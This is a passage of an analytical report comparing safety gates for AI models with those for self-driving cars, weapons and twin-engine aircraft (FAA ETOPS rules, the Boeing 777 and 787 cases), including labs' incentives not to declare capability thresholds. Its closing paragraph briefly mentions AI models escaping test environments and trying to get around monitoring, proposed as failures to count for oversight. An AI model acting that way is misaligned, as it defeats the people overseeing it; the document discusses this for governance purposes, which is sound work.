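The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and no regulator, whereas real laboratories release products repeatedly and can learn from small failures. The model also gives only a weak argument for secrecy. Information about each team's capability raises the risk, but a laboratory could show its test results to an outside gatekeeper without showing them to its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements that let everyone slow down.

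### A reason not to report reaching a threshold

Competition also affects whether a developer admits that a gate applies to it. Suppose that declaring a threshold reached would cost a company 30 units in delay and extra security. If outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering an undeclared crossing, the penalty would have to exceed 300 units to make declaring it the less expensive choice. If an independent tester could catch 60% of such cases, a penalty of just over 50 would be enough. Stricter safeguards give more protection when a company applies them, but they also give it more reason to conclude that they aren't needed yet.

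A company can avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold without lying, because its tests give mixed results and staff who know that one answer means a pause can ask for another experiment. GovAI records Anthropic's admission that its old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare them crossed. Other companies with such thresholds could face the same incentive.

The record fits this account fairly well. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when the burden was reasonable. It declared that it had met its AI research threshold only after it had removed the requirement to pause. OpenAI is the best counterexample, because it rated Astra Critical even though a narrower reading of its own wording would have saved it trouble. But OpenAI also decided how much work "halt further development" would stop, so it controlled how burdensome the rating would be.

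### Evidence of pressure inside the laboratories

The strongest evidence that competition has weakened a gate is Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that it feared falling behind less careful developers. This is a formal statement about a specific rule, and it does not flatter the company. It is also a convenient excuse, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that the promise had become a burden. Still, GovAI largely agreed with the reasoning and considered the problem real.

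*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that competitor clauses could also weaken standards across the industry over time. If a company may set slightly weaker standards than it would like because its rivals have, those rivals can use the same excuse to weaken theirs further.

Reports of shorter testing are somewhat weaker evidence, because they come from unnamed people, but they concern the gate directly. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, because automation saves time on question-and-answer tests but doesn't help an expert who needs weeks to discover what a model can do.

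David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job put him in a good position to know, but a broken culture could have many causes, and in that remark he didn't name a model that OpenAI released despite a failed test because of competition.

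The OpenAI releases that outpaced slow laboratory trials in 2026 came roughly four months, two months and eleven weeks apart. These public dates support only the modest conclusion that the pace limits what testers can learn, whatever the company's motives. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks during the same months, so it did sometimes put its schedule second.

The weakest item is the disputed report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the account from the *Financial Times* and reported that the company called the change streamlining before a stock market listing. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, divided by subject, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

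OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all answer to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn the report. The two agree on much of the new arrangement and disagree mainly about whether it still amounts to a team. The reorganisation might make it harder to see how several risks combine, but it could also put specialists closer to the models they test. Neither account is evidence that OpenAI lowered a safety standard.

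Several of these events happened close to a launch or a planned listing, but timing alone can't establish motive, because careful companies also finish their safety work shortly before a launch. Suppose 80% of companies that rush their tests would release models this often, and 60% of careful companies would too. Seeing such a schedule would then raise the odds that a company rushed from even to only 4 to 3. Better evidence would be a document showing that managers kept a launch date despite a bad result, or a test they cancelled because it might cause a delay.

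### What waiting costs

The best argument against strict gates is that delay can also kill people. Human drivers were involved in more than 37,000 deaths on American roads in 2016. Kalra and Groves (2017) argue in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that regulators should consider how safe automated cars will become as well as how safe they are at launch. Their companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, uses the model to calculate how many more people could die if regulators waited for nearly perfect cars.

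The model accounts for when autonomous cars are introduced, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve and how quickly people adopt them, along with changes in how much Americans drive and how safe ordinary cars are. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
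| Safety at first | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | From the start |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting led to 520,000 more deaths than early introduction in this comparison. Early introduction also saved more lives over the long term in all the other scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

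Very little of this gain comes from the first cars. If automated cars were 10% safer and covered 1% of all miles, they would save about 37 lives a year at the 2016 death toll. If they were 90% safer and covered 80% of miles, they would save nearly 27,000. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumptions that cars learn faster when more of them are on the road and that an early start gets most people using them sooner.

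Kalra told RAND that the right point to launch is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She doesn't recommend launching at the first sign of an advantage, because a serious crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry. The model also leaves out hackers who turn cars into weapons, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, and said he and his employers had no influence on the work.

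RAND's argument is convincing against a demand for near-perfection, but much weaker against California's permits. It depends on the cars already being 10% safer than people, and Kalra conceded that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate this. Uber's test cars in 2018 fell far short of that standard. Waymo has since expanded in steps and collected better evidence at each one, which shows that a company can pass through gates and still learn quickly. A permit that delays one company's expansion by six months is also much less harmful than a 20-year national ban.

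The argument also applies to some weapons. A ship without an automatic defence may lose its crew to a missile that an existing system could have stopped, so delay can lead to deaths. But military planners have no public figure comparable to annual road deaths for measuring the benefit. Enemies also respond to a new weapon by copying it or learning to fool it. An army that learns from its mistakes during a war may kill civilians or start a wider conflict in the process.

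With AI models, delay could slow medical research or leave software flaws unfixed. The possible harm is also far more concentrated than the harm from car crashes, which happen one at a time and give engineers a chance to correct the fault. Suppose a month's delay causes 1,000 deaths by slowing research but reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people. On average, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers that chance by more than one in 10,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the calculation can't settle the dispute as it might for cars.

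Developers can sometimes avoid the choice. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, so those organisations got much of the benefit before any public release.

### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A twin-engine airliner must be able to reach an airport on one engine, so regulators have to decide how far from an airport it can safely fly. The rules for long flights are called ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measures the distance as flying time in still air with one engine stopped.

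In 1953 American rules set the diversion limit at 60 minutes for aircraft with two or three engines. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes how the limit rose to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Regulators also created special limits, including 75 minutes for parts of the Caribbean and western Atlantic, 207 minutes for the North Pacific, and an intermediate step of 138 minutes. Some aircraft are now approved for much longer diversions.

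Airlines asked for many of these extensions, as the FAA openly acknowledged. When the FAA proposed the 207-minute limit, 32 of 44 commenters supported an increase. According to the FAA (2000), the pilots' union APA objected that an increase could be economically desirable without being needed. The condition therefore changed under commercial pressure, as the laboratories' conditions did. But the FAA demanded greater reliability for longer flights, and airlines had years of records to support each extension.

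The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the part of the design rules that covers these flights, sets a maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns for each step. For an aircraft that qualifies through service experience, the rate is averaged over 12 months across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in | Airline's rate that triggers an investigation |
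|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes, or 207 in the North Pacific | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours | 0.03 |
| Other diversions beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours | 0.02 |

An eight-hour flight uses 16 engine-hours. Defense Daily calculated that, at the strictest rate, an engine would shut down about once in 6,200 such flights. At the 180-minute rate, an engine would shut down about once in 3,100 flights, and the chance that the other engine then fails during a full three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. If the two failures are independent, both would happen on roughly one flight in 52 million.

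Regulators could never measure such a rare event directly, so they measure single shutdowns, which are common enough to count. The worldwide fleet normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of experience. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, that would produce about five shutdowns. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 would have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer. Regulators can therefore distinguish a good engine from a mediocre one before it flies three hours from land.

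The rule still leaves room for judgement. The FAA may accept fewer hours of experience or approve a different rate, and a manufacturer can sometimes qualify by listing repairs that would bring the rate down. The airline also needs its own approval. The original rules required it to have a year of experience with the aircraft before 120-minute flights and another year at that level before 180-minute flights.

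### How the regulator withdraws permission

Manufacturers must send the FAA monthly reliability reports on their worldwide fleets, although those with a good record can report quarterly. Airlines must report an engine shutdown within 96 hours. A high shutdown rate triggers an investigation, but an airline doesn't lose its approval for that alone, because one shutdown can distort a small fleet's rate. If poor maintenance or operating practices are to blame, the FAA can reduce that airline's diversion limit.

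This is a sensible way to reduce the incentive to hide failures, because an airline that reports one can expect questions and perhaps repairs but doesn't automatically lose its routes. It would also struggle to conceal a shutdown that the crew, mechanics and engine maker all know about.

In April 2018 the FAA cut the permitted diversion time from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines, which powered about a quarter of the 787 fleet, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Rolls-Royce had found that high thrust could make some compressor blades vibrate until they cracked. After one engine failed, the pilots would normally increase thrust on the other, which made a second failure more likely. Because the two failures were not independent, a low average shutdown rate could not make the long diversion safe.

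A revised order in the Federal Register (2018) took effect on the day of publication, 26 April, before the public could comment. It gave operators four days to change their flight manuals and prohibited ETOPS flights for aircraft using three of the engine's thrust ratings. The regulator acted on engine failures, cracked blades and an engineering analysis, without waiting for a crash at sea.

### The Boeing 777's early approval

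Boeing wanted its 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day in service. A new aircraft normally needed about two years of commercial flying first. The company's production had fallen by about half since 1992, it had spent $4 billion on the 777, and Airbus wanted half the market. The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* cited an analyst who said that, without ETOPS approval, the growing market for routes across the Pacific would be closed to the plane.

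A year before the decision, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing had to do instead of collecting service experience. It had to design the engines to avoid shutdowns, correct the causes of failures on earlier aircraft, and test the fixes. The test programme included 3,000 cycles of engine operation and 1,000 flights by a complete aircraft in airline-like conditions. Failures during testing had to be similar in number and kind to those expected of aircraft that already had 180-minute approval. Before approval, Boeing also had to fix every problem that could endanger a long flight.

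Two of the seven commenters opposed 180-minute approval for aircraft with no experience in real service. One of them suggested starting at 120 minutes and waiting for 20,000 engine-hours with familiar technology, or 50,000 with new technology. Another commenter said that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough from the start. The FAA replied with the example of the Airbus A320. Its measured shutdown rate was 0.14 four months after it entered service and fell to 0.02 a year later, but the high figure came from only two shutdowns in two years, when the fleet was small.

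The same commenter asked the FAA to keep the numerical shutdown rate. The agency refused because tests could not give a statistically significant sample. The arithmetic supports that reason. If the 1,000 flights had averaged four hours, they would have produced 8,000 engine-hours, and engines with a shutdown rate of 0.05 would have had a 67% chance of completing them without a shutdown. The FAA argued that the tests would still expose design faults, since 99% of the problems behind shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within 3,000 cycles.

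So in the most commercially important case under aviation's best-known numerical gate, a board of FAA specialists had to judge whether Boeing had found and fixed the likely causes of failure, which is closer to assessing a safety case than to applying a number.

The FAA approved the Boeing 777 for full ETOPS on 30 May 1995, eight days before the first passenger flight. Aviation Week's *FAA Grants Full ETOPS To Boeing 777, United; JAA Plans 120-Minute Limit* noted that regulators generally granted ETOPS in stages. Some pilots and passenger groups criticised the speed of the approval, though the International Airline Passengers Association said that Boeing had satisfied its concerns.

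European regulators were more cautious. That May, Norris reported in *Flight International* that they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and would require 50,000 engine-hours in service before allowing 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*, European airlines had to wait a year before they could apply for the longer limit.

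Boeing asked for early approval because of commercial pressure, but that doesn't show that the FAA ignored the evidence. The agency had published its conditions a year earlier, and Boeing had completed an expensive test programme. Nobody can know whether the FAA would have refused approval a week before launch if the tests had gone badly, but under its conditions a fault that required a major redesign would delay approval or shorten the permitted diversion.

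The later rules kept this faster route but restored numerical requirements. A manufacturer that relies on analysis must aim for the same shutdown rates and must track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of service. For two-engine aircraft, it must keep doing so until the worldwide shutdown rate is low enough and the FAA considers it stable.

### What cars, weapons and AI models lack

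| What the engine gate relies on | Cars | Weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure that everyone can count | Yes, for crashes | Possibly, but records are secret | No agreed measure |
| Enough failures to estimate a rate | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | Unlikely before a war | Not for catastrophic harm |
| Relevant experience before the next step | Partly, because supervisors prevent failures | Partly, because exercises lack a real enemy | Partly, because tests are easier than the real task |
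| A fairly stable design | No, software changes often | Varies | No, new models arrive within months |
| An outside regulator that can reduce permission | In some states | No, the reviewers work for the Pentagon | Not for most decisions |

The third condition may be the most important. An engine in normal cruise works much the same whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three, so airlines can collect most of the evidence on flights where a failure is easy to survive. The 787 order concerned the main exception, a long diversion at high thrust. Supervised driving gives less direct evidence about how the same car would perform without a supervisor, and tests of a weak AI model give little evidence about a stronger successor.

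Engines also have no opponent, whereas soldiers try to fool weapons and criminals try to get past a model's filters. A rate measured last year for a weapon or a model may therefore be wrong even if the product hasn't changed.

Driverless cars come closest to meeting the conditions. A regulator could set a maximum rate of injury crashes for each size of fleet, require the company to report its miles and crashes every month, and reduce the fleet if the rate rose. California already has the power to limit fleets, but its rules still emphasise test miles before launch. Companies would weaken such a limit if they moved elsewhere, as Uber did when it went to Arizona. Boeing could not do the same with the 777, because American approval did not allow European airlines to fly it on long routes.

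AI companies are much further from such a standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven received no credit for involving internal auditors. They could start by counting smaller failures that might lead to serious ones, such as successful jailbreaks, escapes from test environments and attempts to get around monitoring. An outside body would need to define these events, collect reports of them from every company and calculate their rate per hour of use. These rates would not measure the chance of a catastrophe, but they could give a regulator grounds to restrict a model before one happened.
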